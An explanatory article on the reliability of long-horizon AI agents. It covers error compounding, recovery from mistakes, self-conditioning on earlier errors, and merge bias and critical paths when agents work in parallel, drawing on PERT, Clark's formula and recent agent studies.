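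The paper is right that correlation makes the number of errors vary more from run to run. But if the average number of errors stays the same, correlation also concentrates them in fewer runs, so more runs have none. Suppose a task has ten steps and each goes wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, 35% of runs have none, but if they all occur in the same tenth of the runs, 90% have none. The formula in the paper's appendix subtracts a term for positive correlation where it should add one.

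Success can fall faster than the product rule predicts only if an agent's steps are less reliable in long tasks than in short ones, even when all earlier steps have succeeded. One of the paper's findings suggests that long tasks have harder steps. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it had finished any subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest, and DeepSeek V3's share rose from 2% to 11%. The longest tasks may be harder from the start, or their first subtasks may be bigger. Either is more likely than the paper's explanation, correlated errors, because an agent that fails at the first subtask has had little chance to build on earlier mistakes.

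### How human time relates to difficulty

All these curves assume that a task's difficulty for an AI system increases smoothly with the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty based on which systems succeeded at it, then related difficulty to human time with a spline, a flexible curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others.

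Difficulty hardly increased between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, it rose by roughly the same amount each time human time doubled. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The spline also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's type of curve on all twelve of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2–15 minutes, and the two approaches gave nearly the same success curves for the strongest systems.

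No single value of k fits a flat stretch like this. The hazard rate is close to zero where success barely changes with length, and it has to rise again when tasks start getting harder after 30 minutes, but a Weibull curve's hazard rate can only fall, only rise or stay constant. The fitted k therefore reflects METR's tasks as well as the agents, and it could change with a different set of tasks.

*BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates difficulty from several benchmarks, instead finds a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. The two findings are compatible, because a straight line can fit a wide range well and still miss a flat stretch inside it. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's horizons closely matched a rescaled version of their own estimates of each system's ability, before the spline converts those estimates into human time.

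The relationship is least certain for the longest tasks. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks used for these fits, none of which is longer than about 30 hours. According to the statistician who commented on Moss's post, people had completed only about five of the thirty longest tasks under timed conditions. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising at the same pace beyond the range of these tasks. Horizons could lengthen quickly with little gain in ability if difficulty rose more slowly, or only slightly despite a real gain if it rose faster.

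## What happens inside a run after the first mistake?

We have to follow individual runs past the first mistake to find out whether an agent becomes more or less reliable as it works. Agents sometimes notice a mistake and fix it, but the product rule treats the first mistake as the end of the run.

### A model with recovery

Suppose that after each step an agent is either on track, with no unrepaired mistakes in its work, or off track. An agent on track makes a mistake at the next step with probability e. An agent off track repairs its work at the next step with probability r. If xₜ is the chance of being on track after t steps, then:

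xₜ₊₁ = (1 − e)xₜ + r(1 − xₜ)

For an agent that starts on track, the solution is:

xₜ = r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)^t

If r = 0, this becomes (1 − e)^t, the geometric decline of the product rule. If r is above zero, the second term shrinks towards zero as the task goes on, and the chance of being on track settles at r/(e + r). With e = 0.05 and r = 0.20, it settles at 0.20/0.25, or 80%, and stays there however long the task runs. The agent keeps making mistakes, but each lasts five steps on average.

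The 80% is the chance that the work is sound when the run ends. Almost every run of 100 steps includes a mistake, since the chance of getting every step right is only 0.6%. Recovery therefore helps only if the final state is what counts and the agent can undo the damage. A program that broke at step 40 and works at step 100 is as good as one that never broke. But if the agent emails confidential figures to the wrong customer at step 40, it can't undo the disclosure later.

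We can add such damage to the model by supposing that one mistake in ten is beyond repair.

| Steps | On track, no recovery | On track, every mistake repairable | On track, one mistake in ten beyond repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 81% | 79% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 80% | 54% |
| 500 | almost 0% | 80% | 11% |

The geometric decline returns in the last column, but it is much slower. The chance of being on track halves about every 170 steps, compared with every 13 or 14 steps without recovery. This agent's success on long tasks therefore depends mainly on how often it makes mistakes it can't repair, rather than on its overall mistake rate.

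*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) develops a more detailed model of the same kind. It sorts the steps in recorded agent runs into several states, estimates the chance of moving between them, and calculates how likely a run is to succeed before a fatal failure.

### How often do agents recover?

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring e and r. They studied 2,518 runs, mostly on software repairs and command-line tasks, using human labels that mark each step in those two domains as right or wrong. In software repairs, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. The corresponding rates for command-line tasks were 5.3% and 58.1%.

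If we read these figures as e and r, the model predicts that agents will be on track about 95% of the time in software and 89% in the terminal. But when a run contained a mistake, agents solved the task in 72% of software runs and only 19% of terminal runs. The prediction fails because an agent can take a correct step without being back on track. Each step is labelled based on what the agent knew at the time, so an agent can act sensibly for the rest of the run even though an earlier mistake has already ruined the work. In 84.1% of failed runs in the two domains, the last step was labelled correct.

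Rahman and colleagues also conclude that one wrong step makes the next step 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Wrong steps do cluster, but that doesn't show that one causes the next. A mix of easy and hard tasks, which can produce a falling hazard rate, can also produce this clustering even if no mistake leads to another.

Their comparison of the two domains suggests that recovery depends heavily on the task. Software agents failed to catch the mistake through their own reasoning in 76% of cases, but a failing test or error message often exposed it. Terminal agents usually noticed that something was wrong but still couldn't fix it. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven. The authors call these recovery results directional because the samples are smaller.

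In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 1,403 errors in desktop and web tasks. Agents repaired 54.8% of the desktop errors and 32.8% of the web errors without help. Successful repairs took a median of two steps on the desktop and three on the web.

That pattern doesn't fit a constant r. If half of all errors disappeared within two steps and the rest kept disappearing at the same rate, about 97% would be gone after ten. Instead, a large share lasted until the run ended. Some of these came too late in the run to fix, but most errors seem to be either easy to repair right away or very hard to repair at all.

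The product rule also applies to repairs, so repairing only some of the errors did little good. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 18.0% of those in which they repaired some, and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none.

#### Silent errors

The errors that last longest tend to be silent errors, which nobody notices at first and which later work builds on. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) had six computer-use agents continue from points in their own failed runs. Without a hint, the agents noticed something was wrong in only 19.8% to 37.7% of cases, and took an average of 9.3 to 42.1 steps to do so. Most of the failures came from bad high-level decisions, which, unlike a mistyped command, don't trigger an error message.

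Agents often have the evidence they need to notice a mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original fault typically appeared less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The rate of ignoring evidence across all runs must be lower, because the sample excludes runs in which an agent saw the evidence and saved the task.

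In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. If it had rechecked the recipient, it could have sent the message again, but it would also have had to restore the account's name.

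### Do an agent's errors cause more errors?

So far we have treated e as constant for an agent on track. Sinha and colleagues tested whether an agent's accuracy falls because it can see its own earlier mistakes. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, they gave the model one word, and it had to look up the number and add it to a running total. The model had the complete plan and all the knowledge it needed, so it could fail only in carrying out the plan.

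The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without an error. That implies an average accuracy of at most about 95.5% per turn. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers marked a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even when that total was wrong, so errors carried over from earlier totals don't explain the decline.

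The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Larger models handled long histories better, and very large ones such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect when the history was entirely correct. But the more errors the history contained, the less accurate even these models became. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that models learn in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and that a list of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum.

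Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 did not drop even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to succeed at the task rather than continue a pattern. They also worked out each turn without looking back at their old answers. Reasoning also increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude-4 Sonnet 432, while the largest models that answered directly could not do more than six.

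Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading descriptions of failed runs. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, resembled it, as did 33% on a shopping benchmark and 48% on a household simulation. These estimates are weak evidence, since an agent may also repeat a failed action because it can't find a better one.

Later experiments confirm that wrong answers in a model's context can lower its performance, but the results differ on which models are vulnerable. According to *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), showing small coding models their own failed program lowered their scores by 6.1 percentage points. Showing them correct solutions to other problems did not, so the extra text was not the cause. A model with 7 billion parameters showed no such drop. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports performance losses of 10% to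 62% after models saw wrong answers, with no strong link between a model's initial competence and its vulnerability.

Deleting a bad history can reduce the errors it causes. In the running-total task, Gemma3 12B improved when it could see only the most recent turns. But an agent's history is also its record of what it has done to files, accounts and databases, and an agent that has forgotten deleting a file will carry on as if the file were still there. The title of *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) gives its main finding. The paper also notes that researchers had established self-conditioning only with invented histories and no outside environment.

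#### Falling accuracy in long runs

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* tracks accuracy through 10,664 runs by nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. The models did four kinds of artificial task: keeping account balances, following a variable through a series of changes, editing a short string repeatedly, and using a tool to follow a hidden chain of links. In long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last.

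The paper takes this to mean that the risk of error rises during a run, which seems to conflict with its other main result. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best-fitting curve was geometric, which assumes constant risk. The two-state model can reconcile these findings. If e is constant and r is close to zero, the chance of an error-free run declines geometrically, while average step accuracy falls because a growing share of runs is off track. The paper's average includes steps from before and after the first error, so it can't show that agents still on track became less reliable.

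The paper claims that every model's success rate must eventually fall below any fixed target, which the author calls "a mathematical certainty", but this also depends on whether agents can recover from mistakes. In these tasks agents rarely recovered, so nearly every error caused failure. Where agents can recover, only mistakes they can't repair can push the success rate below every target.

In these tests, shortening the models' history made success fall faster as tasks grew, the opposite of its effect on running totals. A running total needs only the last number, but the other tasks may need details from further back.

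### Where runs break

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark for finding the point at which agents fail as the same kind of task gets longer. The researchers lengthened tasks in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 runs from GPT-5-mini and Claude-4 Sonnet.

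In HORIZON, success typically held steady or declined gently as tasks grew longer, then dropped sharply. The drop came almost immediately in web and robot tasks and later in operating system and database tasks. Under the product rule with equally hard subtasks, each added subtask removes the same proportion of successes, so the biggest drop should come first. A late, steep drop means that the added subtasks are riskier than the early ones, the reverse of the falling hazard rate across METR's tasks. Because HORIZON lengthens the same tasks, differences between easy and hard tasks are less likely to hide such a rise in risk. But some of the added subtasks may be harder, so HORIZON doesn't prove that agents get worse as they work.

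An AI judge, which the researchers had checked against one person's labels on 40 runs, sorted the failures by cause. Bad plans for parts of the task, forgotten instructions and lost information were major causes. The researchers argue that a bad plan is especially damaging early because later actions depend on it, so a mistake the agent could have repaired becomes permanent.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026) studied a method in *LEAD* that rules out recovery by design. They split a puzzle into single moves and made a fresh model call for each one, showing the model only the current board and the winning strategy. The model can't copy its old mistakes because it never sees them, but it also can't tell when the board it receives is already wrong. They call this the "no-recovery bottleneck".

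In the harder puzzle, Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two rows of n pieces in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Models made almost no errors on most moves but got a few moves wrong more than half the time, often by adding or dropping a piece when they copied a long row. Calling the model repeatedly and taking a vote didn't help with those moves because most answers contained the same error.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy gives the model slightly more context. When the model's answers disagree, it predicts eight moves ahead from both the current board and the previous one, and the votes come from these longer predictions. On the hardest move of a 15-piece puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier. With 13 pieces a side, or 195 moves, the method raised o4-mini's success rate from 0% with ordinary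 voting to 76%. With 15 pieces, it raised GPT-5.2's rate from 0% to 100%. The method used almost five times as much text for o4-mini.

This is a puzzle with a known solution, so the exact figures won't transfer to office work. But it shows that a model can have high average accuracy per step and still get one particular step wrong nearly every time, and that a little context from before that step can be enough for the model to get it right.

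### Steady decay or all-or-nothing outcomes?

*The Horizon Gap* concludes that long runs either go well or derail completely, rather than getting gradually worse, and that researchers can't yet predict which will happen. Its main evidence is Vending-Bench, a simulation in which agents run a vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear link to the model's context window filling up.

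This is more compatible with steady decay than it seems. Under the product rule, too, each run either survives or fails, and the smooth curve is an average over many runs. If derailments occur at a constant rate, average success declines geometrically even though no single run declines gradually. To reject the constant-rate model, we would need to know when derailments happen. The survey cites research on coding agents that found signs of trouble before failure, which suggests that the risk depends on how the run has gone so far.

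In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 3.8% to 14.0% of steps were labelled wrong in successful runs, depending on the benchmark, compared with 31.9% to 64.6% in failed ones. Their labelling rule widens the gap, because every step that depends on a mistake counts as wrong until the agent corrects it. Still, the successful runs contained mistakes, which contradicts a model in which the first mistake is always fatal. The survey's description is reasonable for runs that go badly wrong, but it is based on a few studies that give little information about how common such runs are in ordinary work.

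### Newer and stronger models

The self-conditioning results are the least likely to apply to the best agents of late 2026, because those agents reason before they act. But the evidence that reasoning fixes self-conditioning comes from one family of models adding up numbers. The collapse of GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku within sixteen steps is also weak evidence about agents that can finish a day's software work.

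Recovery has improved with newer models. Duan and colleagues compared three desktop agents on tasks where all three made errors, and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4%. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the much smaller Qwen3-8B recovered from only 18.7% of its wrong steps, although the tasks and the judge were different. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* found that the agents that did best from a fresh start were also better at noticing that a run had gone wrong, but even the best missed more than 60% of failures.

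Better models may still need feedback from the environment. Even a more capable agent can't respond to a test that doesn't exist or take back an email it has sent. Hard steps may also persist, though in different places. GPT-5.2 could handle puzzle sizes at which o4-mini failed, but it had trouble with particular steps in larger puzzles.

The strongest agents finish much longer projects than older ones, so they must make fewer mistakes, repair more of them, or both. We can't tell which from success rates alone. An agent with e = 0.05 and r = 0.20 and another with e = 0.005 and r = 0.02 are both on track 80% of the time in the long run, but the first makes ten times as many mistakes. If one in ten mistakes is beyond repair, the second agent is much safer for a long task.

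## How do delays spread through dependent and parallel subtasks?

Repairing a mistake may save the run, but it takes time. Slow tools, busy servers and unexpectedly large subtasks also cause delays. Whether a delay holds up the whole task depends on where in the network it occurs. If planning takes an extra hour in the six-subtask project, everything after it starts an hour late. If module A takes an extra hour, the project finishes later only if module A then finishes after modules B and C.

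In project planning, a branch's slack is the time it can lose without delaying the end of the project. If a branch has two hours of slack, a one-hour delay has no effect on the project's finish time, but a three-hour delay makes the project finish an hour later.

### Delays in a chain

A single chain of subtasks has no slack, so a delay in any subtask delays the whole task by the same amount. Time saved on a subtask likewise shortens the whole task, if each subtask starts as soon as its input is ready. The expected completion time is therefore the sum of the average durations, even if the durations are correlated.

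How much the total duration of a chain varies depends on whether the subtask durations are correlated. If they are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of subtasks. For example, a module that is equally likely to take 3 or 5 hours has an average of 4 hours and a standard deviation of 1 hour, or 25% of the average. A chain of sixteen such modules averages 64 hours with a standard deviation of 4 hours, or about 6%, because the slow modules and the fast ones mostly cancel out.

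Delays don't cancel out if the subtasks share a cause of delay. *PERT 21* (Trietsch and Baker, 2011) represents such a cause as a random factor B that multiplies every duration in a project. B might reflect the productivity of a building firm's crew or, for an agent, how busy the model's servers are that day. Adding subtasks doesn't average B away, because B is the same for all of them. This table assumes that B has a standard deviation of 20% of its average.

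| Modules in the chain | Relative spread if independent | Relative spread with a shared factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 32% |
| 16 | 6% | 21% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 20% |

An agent's calls to a model can be delayed by shared causes. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) timed calls to models from several companies over five days and found that response times varied a lot, and that the amount of variation differed from day to day. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides (2026), in *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale*, replayed real students' questions to a tutoring system built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the ordinary pay-as-you-go service, the median response time rose from 4.1 seconds with one user to 9.3 seconds with forty. When an agent makes hundreds of calls in a busy hour, the fast calls therefore can't be relied on to offset the slow ones.

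### Delays at a merge point

In the six-subtask project, modules A, B and C each take 3 or 5 hours, with equal probability. If they are independent, there are eight equally likely combinations, and all three modules take 3 hours in only one of them. In the other seven, at least one module takes 5 hours and integration has to wait for it. The average wait is:

1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 5 = 4.75 hours

The project therefore takes 1 + 4.75 + 2 + 1 = 8.75 hours on average, not 8. The extra 45 minutes is merge bias, which arises even though each module averages 4 hours. The project finishes in 7 hours one time in eight. Otherwise it takes 9 hours and misses an 8-hour deadline.

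Work at a merge point starts on time only if every branch leading into it is on time, so the product rule applies to punctuality too. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor of federal programmes, gives the example of two independent branches that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is 36%, and with a third such branch it falls to 22%. GAO also describes the schedule for a US Coast Guard ship in which 57 paths led into one delivery milestone. If each path had an independent 99% chance of being on time, the milestone would be on time 56% of the time. At 95% per path, that would fall to 5%.

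Merge bias could help explain a puzzle in *Cascading Effects* (Curran, Guven and colleagues, 2024), a study of a large US defence programme. A typical team finished most of its tasks on or ahead of plan, yet programmes like this consistently run late. The paper focuses on how delays spread through the network, but it also suggests that teams may report tasks as finished before they are or leave necessary work out of the original plan, so the puzzle doesn't prove merge bias.

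Merge bias shrinks when branches tend to be slow together. If the three modules always match, all taking 3 hours or all taking 5, the project averages 8 hours with no merge bias. If a shared cause makes all three durations equal in half of the runs and they are independent in the other half, the bias is 22.5 minutes.

Correlation between delays therefore makes a chain's completion time less predictable without changing its average. At a merge point, it lowers the average completion time, because fewer runs have to wait for a single slow branch, provided each branch's own average stays the same. Busy servers that slow down every branch raise those averages, so they still delay the project.

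### Clark's formula for two branches

Real durations rarely take just two values. Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, covered durations that follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Suppose two branches have average durations μ₁ and μ₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and correlation ρ. We first calculate a, the standard deviation of the difference between them, and α, the gap between their averages in units of a:

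a = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

α = (μ₁ − μ₂) / a

The average time until both branches have finished is then:

E[max] = μ₁Φ(α) + μ₂Φ(−α) + aφ(α)

Here φ(α) is the height of the standard bell curve at α, and Φ(α) is the area under the curve to the left of α. This area is also the probability that the first branch finishes last, so the first two terms weight each branch's average time by the probability that it finishes last.

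Suppose the first branch averages 4 hours, both branches have a standard deviation of 1 hour, and they are independent.

| Average of the second branch | Average time until both finish | Merge bias |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 4.56 hours | 34 minutes |
| 3 hours | 4.20 hours | 12 minutes |
| 2 hours | 4.05 hours | 3 minutes |

Merge bias is largest when the branches have similar average finish times. A branch that usually finishes two hours before the others has enough slack that it rarely delays the merge.

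In the formula, positive correlation between branches reduces the bias. With two 4-hour branches, a correlation of 0.5 lowers it from 34 minutes to 24. With a correlation of 1, a is zero and the bias disappears, as it did for the three modules. But if one branch has a standard deviation of 1 hour and the other 2 hours, a is still 1 hour and the bias is 24 minutes even with perfect correlation. This is because the steadier branch finishes last in good conditions and the more variable one finishes last in bad conditions.

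Clark's formula is exact for two normal durations. For more than two, planners can treat the later of the first two finishing times as another normal duration, combine it with the third, and so on. For three equal branches, this gives a merge bias of 0.848 standard deviations, compared with the exact value of 0.846. The order of the branches can affect the result, but *Propagating Elevation-Map Uncertainty Through the Contact Maximum in Closed Form* (2026), a robotics paper that uses the same method, found that changing the order typically moved the average by less than 0.1%.

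### Many branches and rare long delays

For n independent branches with the same normal distribution, the merge bias in standard deviations is:

n ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx

This is a special case of a formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022). Here, any of the n branches can finish last, and if that branch takes x, the other n − 1 must all take less than x, which has probability Φ(x)^(n−1).

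The normal distribution is a poor fit for how long much real work takes. Trietsch and Baker found that activity times in data from past projects fitted a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of very slow cases. In about half of their data sets, the standard deviation was at least as large as the average. The next table compares branches with normally distributed times to branches with lognormal times whose standard deviation equals their average.

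| Parallel branches | Merge bias, normal | Merge bias, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations | 0.44 standard deviations |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.89 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.11 |

With two or three branches, the long tail slightly lowers the bias, because very slow cases are rare and most durations are below average. With a hundred branches, at least one very slow case is almost certain. If each lognormal branch takes an hour on average, ten parallel branches take 2.9 hours to all finish, and a hundred take 6.1 hours.

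A request to a large website may need replies from many servers, so one slow server can delay the whole request. If each server is slow 1% of the time, independently of the others, a request that needs 100 servers is slow 1 − 0.99^100 = 63% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a scaffold that starts 100 copies of a model at once and waits for all of them. Suppose each copy normally takes 10 minutes but has a 1% chance of taking an hour. One copy takes 10.5 minutes on average, but the last of the 100 finishes after about 42 minutes on average.

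Speeding up the slowest cases can reduce this kind of delay, even if the typical case doesn't change. In the last example, stopping and replacing any copy still running after 15 minutes would help far more than making every copy 10% faster, as long as the replacements usually worked.

### Why PERT's dates are too early

For the six-subtask project, PERT uses one of the three equal paths and predicts 8 hours, with a standard deviation of 1 hour. Under PERT's assumption of a normal distribution, the project has a 50% chance of finishing within 8 hours, but the true chance is 12.5%.

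PERT's error at merge points is always an underestimate. In each run, the longest path is at least as long as the path PERT chose in advance, and sometimes longer, so the average of the longest paths can't be less than the average of the chosen path. Trietsch and Baker call the difference the Jensen gap, after Jensen's inequality, which explains it.

The size of the error depends on the network. According to Sullivan and Hayya, an early analysis found errors of up to 33% in the expected completion time in extreme cases, but usually less than 5% or 10%. The 8-hour estimate for the six-subtask project is within the usual range, at about 9% below the true average.

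An error of that size in the average can have a much bigger effect on the chance of meeting a deadline. Hulett (2000), in *Project schedule risk analysis*, describes three identical parallel paths, each with five activities and an average duration of 21 days. The PERT estimate for the project is 21 days, but the true average is about 24. Each path has a 45% chance of finishing within 21 days, so all three do so only 0.45³ ≈ 9% of the time.

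#### Monte Carlo simulation

Hulett got these results with Monte Carlo simulation, a method that R. M. Van Slyke proposed for project networks in 1963. The computer picks a random duration for every activity, records the length of the longest path, and repeats this thousands of times. The average of the recorded lengths estimates the expected completion time, and the share below a deadline estimates the chance of meeting it. In 10,000 simulations of the six-subtask project, about 1,250 would take 7 hours and 8,750 would take 9 hours.

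Simulation corrects the merge bias in PERT because it doesn't assume that the same path is always the longest. It also works for networks and distributions that are too complicated for Clark's formula. A laptop can now simulate a network of this size thousands of times in less than a second, so the cost of computing is no longer the serious objection it was in the 1960s.

#### The criticality index

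Simulation also shows which subtasks are most likely to delay a project. A subtask's criticality index is the share of simulations in which it is on the longest path. Planning, integration and testing have an index of 100% in the six-subtask project because every path goes through them.

The index can identify risks that averages hide. Suppose a project has two parallel branches. Branch A always takes 4.5 hours, while branch B takes 2 or 6 hours with equal probability, for an average of 4. PERT treats A as the critical path and predicts 4.5 hours. But B finishes last half of the time, so both branches have an index of 50% and the project takes 5.25 hours on average.

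The index can also be used to estimate how much time a small improvement would save. Cutting half an hour from branch A saves half an hour only in the runs where A finishes last, which averages to 15 minutes across all runs. Cutting half an hour from a subtask with an index of 100% saves the full half hour. This calculation overestimates the savings from a large cut, because another branch may become the longest.

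*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the critical path to train an AI system to organise a team of agents. It states that work off the critical path doesn't affect wall-clock time. That is true within a single run, but a subtask with plenty of slack in one run may finish last in the next.

### How good are the estimates?

In *Research Notes for Chapter 19*, Baker and Trietsch (2024) warn that simulation can't estimate merge bias correctly if the durations and correlations it uses are wrong. In their 2011 paper, they argue that PERT's inputs are usually wrong in three ways.

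The first problem is that PERT assumes durations follow a beta distribution, which has a fixed minimum and maximum. Trietsch and Baker show that PERT's formulas work well only when the standard deviation is at most 66% of the average. The standard deviation exceeded that limit in 80% of the cases they tested.

The second problem is a lack of calibration. PERT's developers recognised from the start that planners should compare past estimates with actual durations and correct for any bias, but PERT in practice still omits this step. The third problem is the assumption that activities are independent, which makes large projects look much more predictable than they are.

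Trietsch and Baker tested PERT's assumptions on two groups of completed projects. In the first group, eight of the nine projects would have missed dates that PERT gave a 90% chance of meeting, mainly because the planners' estimates were too optimistic. In the second group, of five projects, one took so long that the chance under PERT was no more than 0.3%, and two finished so early that the chance was less than 1%. PERT assumes that task durations are independent, which made its predicted range too narrow. This can explain errors in both directions, whereas optimism can't.

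These tests added up all the activity times in each project as if the activities formed one chain, so merge bias did not contribute to the failures. A planner who corrected for merge bias but kept the optimistic estimates and the independence assumption would still set bad deadlines. The samples are small and come from human projects, but the same mistakes are possible with agents.

Trietsch and Baker address this by estimating both the typical bias and the shared factor B from a history of similar projects. Accurate data should be easier to collect for agents, because a scaffold can log exactly when each subtask starts and finishes. Human workers sometimes report an early finish as "on time", which Trietsch and Baker had to correct for in their data. But companies release new models every few months, so agent logs may soon be out of date.

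### Delays in real agent systems

Few researchers have measured how delays combine when agents work in parallel. Most existing studies cover calls lasting seconds, count steps instead of time, or come from model training. They offer very little evidence about completion times for networks of agents on projects that take many hours.

Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides come closest to measuring merge bias directly. In their tutoring system, three agents work in parallel on a student's question, and a fourth combines their answers. One of the three uses the lecture video, one looks at the student's code and one gives general guidance. With ten users on the ordinary service, the three agents' individual median times were 2.9 to 3.0 seconds, but the median time for all three to finish was 4.0 seconds. On a more expensive priority service, the individual medians were 1.7 to 2.2 seconds, and the median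 time for all three to finish was 2.4 seconds.

The paper reports these increases as 37% and 27%, but it compares the combined time with a typical agent's time. Part of the difference arises because the video agent is usually slower than the others. Compared with the slowest agent's median, the increases are about 33% and 9%. This comparison is closer to the definition of merge bias, although it uses medians instead of averages. The more consistent priority service therefore reduced merge bias by more than the paper's figures suggest.

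The study also recorded how often each agent finished last, which is in effect a criticality index. The video agent was last most often, in 50–54% of requests, which the paper attributes to its longer input. The guidance agent was last in 24–26% and the code agent in 21–24%. These shares hardly changed with the number of users or the type of service. A developer who sped up only the video agent would therefore still have to wait for one of the others in many requests.

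Designers can easily overlook merge bias, the extra delay from waiting for the slowest of several parallel subtasks. *AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) describes a system that spends 28 seconds preparing and then scores research papers in parallel. One scoring call takes 25.4 seconds on average, so the paper's estimate is 53.3 seconds in total, whether the system scores one research paper or five. But the call times varied widely, with a median of 22 seconds and a maximum of 58. If they are independent and roughly lognormal, the slowest of five calls takes about 40 to 45 seconds on average. This raises the total for five papers to around 70 seconds and reduces the speedup over scoring them one by one from 2.9 times to about 2.2.

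#### Stragglers

Computer scientists call a worker that holds up the rest a straggler. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026), teams of one to five agents worked on sets of twenty small programming subtasks. In each round, the researchers measured the gap between the slowest agent's time and the average. The median gap was 2.64 seconds when each agent had a fixed list of subtasks and 1.42 seconds when agents could choose their own. The gap also grew with team size, as the theory of merge bias predicts.

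Letting agents choose their own subtasks reduced the waiting because a fast agent could take over work from a slow one. But poor coordination made these teams slower overall than a single agent. They worked at 0.88 times its speed, while teams with fixed lists typically worked at 1.36 times its speed.

Mieczkowski and colleagues compared the speedups with Amdahl's law, a standard formula for the most that parallel work can save. If a share p of the work can run in parallel on s workers, the greatest possible speedup is:

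1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the six-subtask project, the modules account for 12 of the 16 hours of work, so p is 0.75. With three agents, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 2, or 8 hours. Merge bias raises the average to 8.75 hours and cuts the speedup to 1.83. Amdahl's law leaves out this delay because it assumes that the parallel work divides evenly and all the workers finish together. In the experiment, even teams with mostly independent subtasks fell significantly short of the limit, though the shortfall varied between models.

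#### Critical paths

In *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a main agent searches the web for hard-to-find facts and can hand parts of the search to several subagents at once. The researchers measured the critical path by counting the main agent's steps and adding the longest subagent's steps each time it delegated. The total number of steps was only 1.35 to 1.71 times the number on the critical path, depending on the model and its training. Roughly 60% to 75% of all steps were therefore on the critical path, which leaves limited room for extra subagents to save time.

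Wu and colleagues point out that this ratio can be a misleading measure of efficiency, because adding a useless subagent raises it without making anything faster. The length of the critical path is more informative. After further training, their best system's critical path fell from 403 steps per question to 244, with slightly higher accuracy. The ratio rose from 1.35 to 1.71, which suggests that about half of the reduction came from doing more of the work in parallel and the rest from doing fewer steps overall.

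Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in *SwarmBench* when they measured actual time. Of ten models that each managed a team of subagents, Kimi-K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with only a moderate number. Running many subagents doesn't help if they repeat each other's work or wait for the same slow subtask.

The critical path may also run mostly through tools rather than the model. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) timed ten agent applications and found that components other than the model, such as databases, searches and test environments, dominated the critical path in half of them. In one research application, running experiments took 90% of the time, so a model twice as fast would have shortened its runs by at most 5%.

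#### Long and unpredictable runs

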